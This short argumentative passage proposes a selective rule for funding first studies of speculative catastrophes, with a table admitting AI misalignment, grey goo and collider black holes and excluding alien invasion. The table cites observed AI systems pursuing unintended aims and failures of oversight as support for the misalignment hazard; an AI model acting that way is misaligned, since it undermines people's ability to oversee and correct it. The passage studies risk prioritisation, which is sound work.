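A rule that admits AI misalignment is not much use if it also admits every other speculative catastrophe. An expected-value rule does this when funders accept claims about 10⁵² future lives. So does Leben's appeal to infinite losses, unless the plausibility threshold does nearly all the screening.

A more selective rule would allow a cheap first study of a hazard if the people proposing it can describe the steps to a catastrophe, if observation or a published theory supports at least some of those steps, and if an affordable study could change the estimate of the risk.

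| Hazard | Support for the steps | What a study could examine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misalignment | Observed unintended aims and failures of oversight | Behaviour of new systems and methods of control | In |
| Grey goo | Living cells copy themselves, and engineers have proposed machines that would | Whether the chemistry is possible | In |
| Black hole from a collider | A published theory with extra dimensions | The survival of old, dense stars | In |
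| Alien invasion | None | Very little | Out |
| Radio signal that provokes an unknown force | None | Nothing | Out |

The rule lets in two hazards that nearly all experts now dismiss, largely because scientists examined the claims. A first study can therefore correct false alarms like these. If 1,000 such claims each took a week of work by someone who costs $150,000 a year, the total would be about $3 million.

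Research on AI misalignment would have to be justified again at each later, more expensive stage. Old stars have survived cosmic-ray collisions, which is evidence against the fears about colliders. There is no comparable evidence against AI misalignment, so it may be harder to dismiss.
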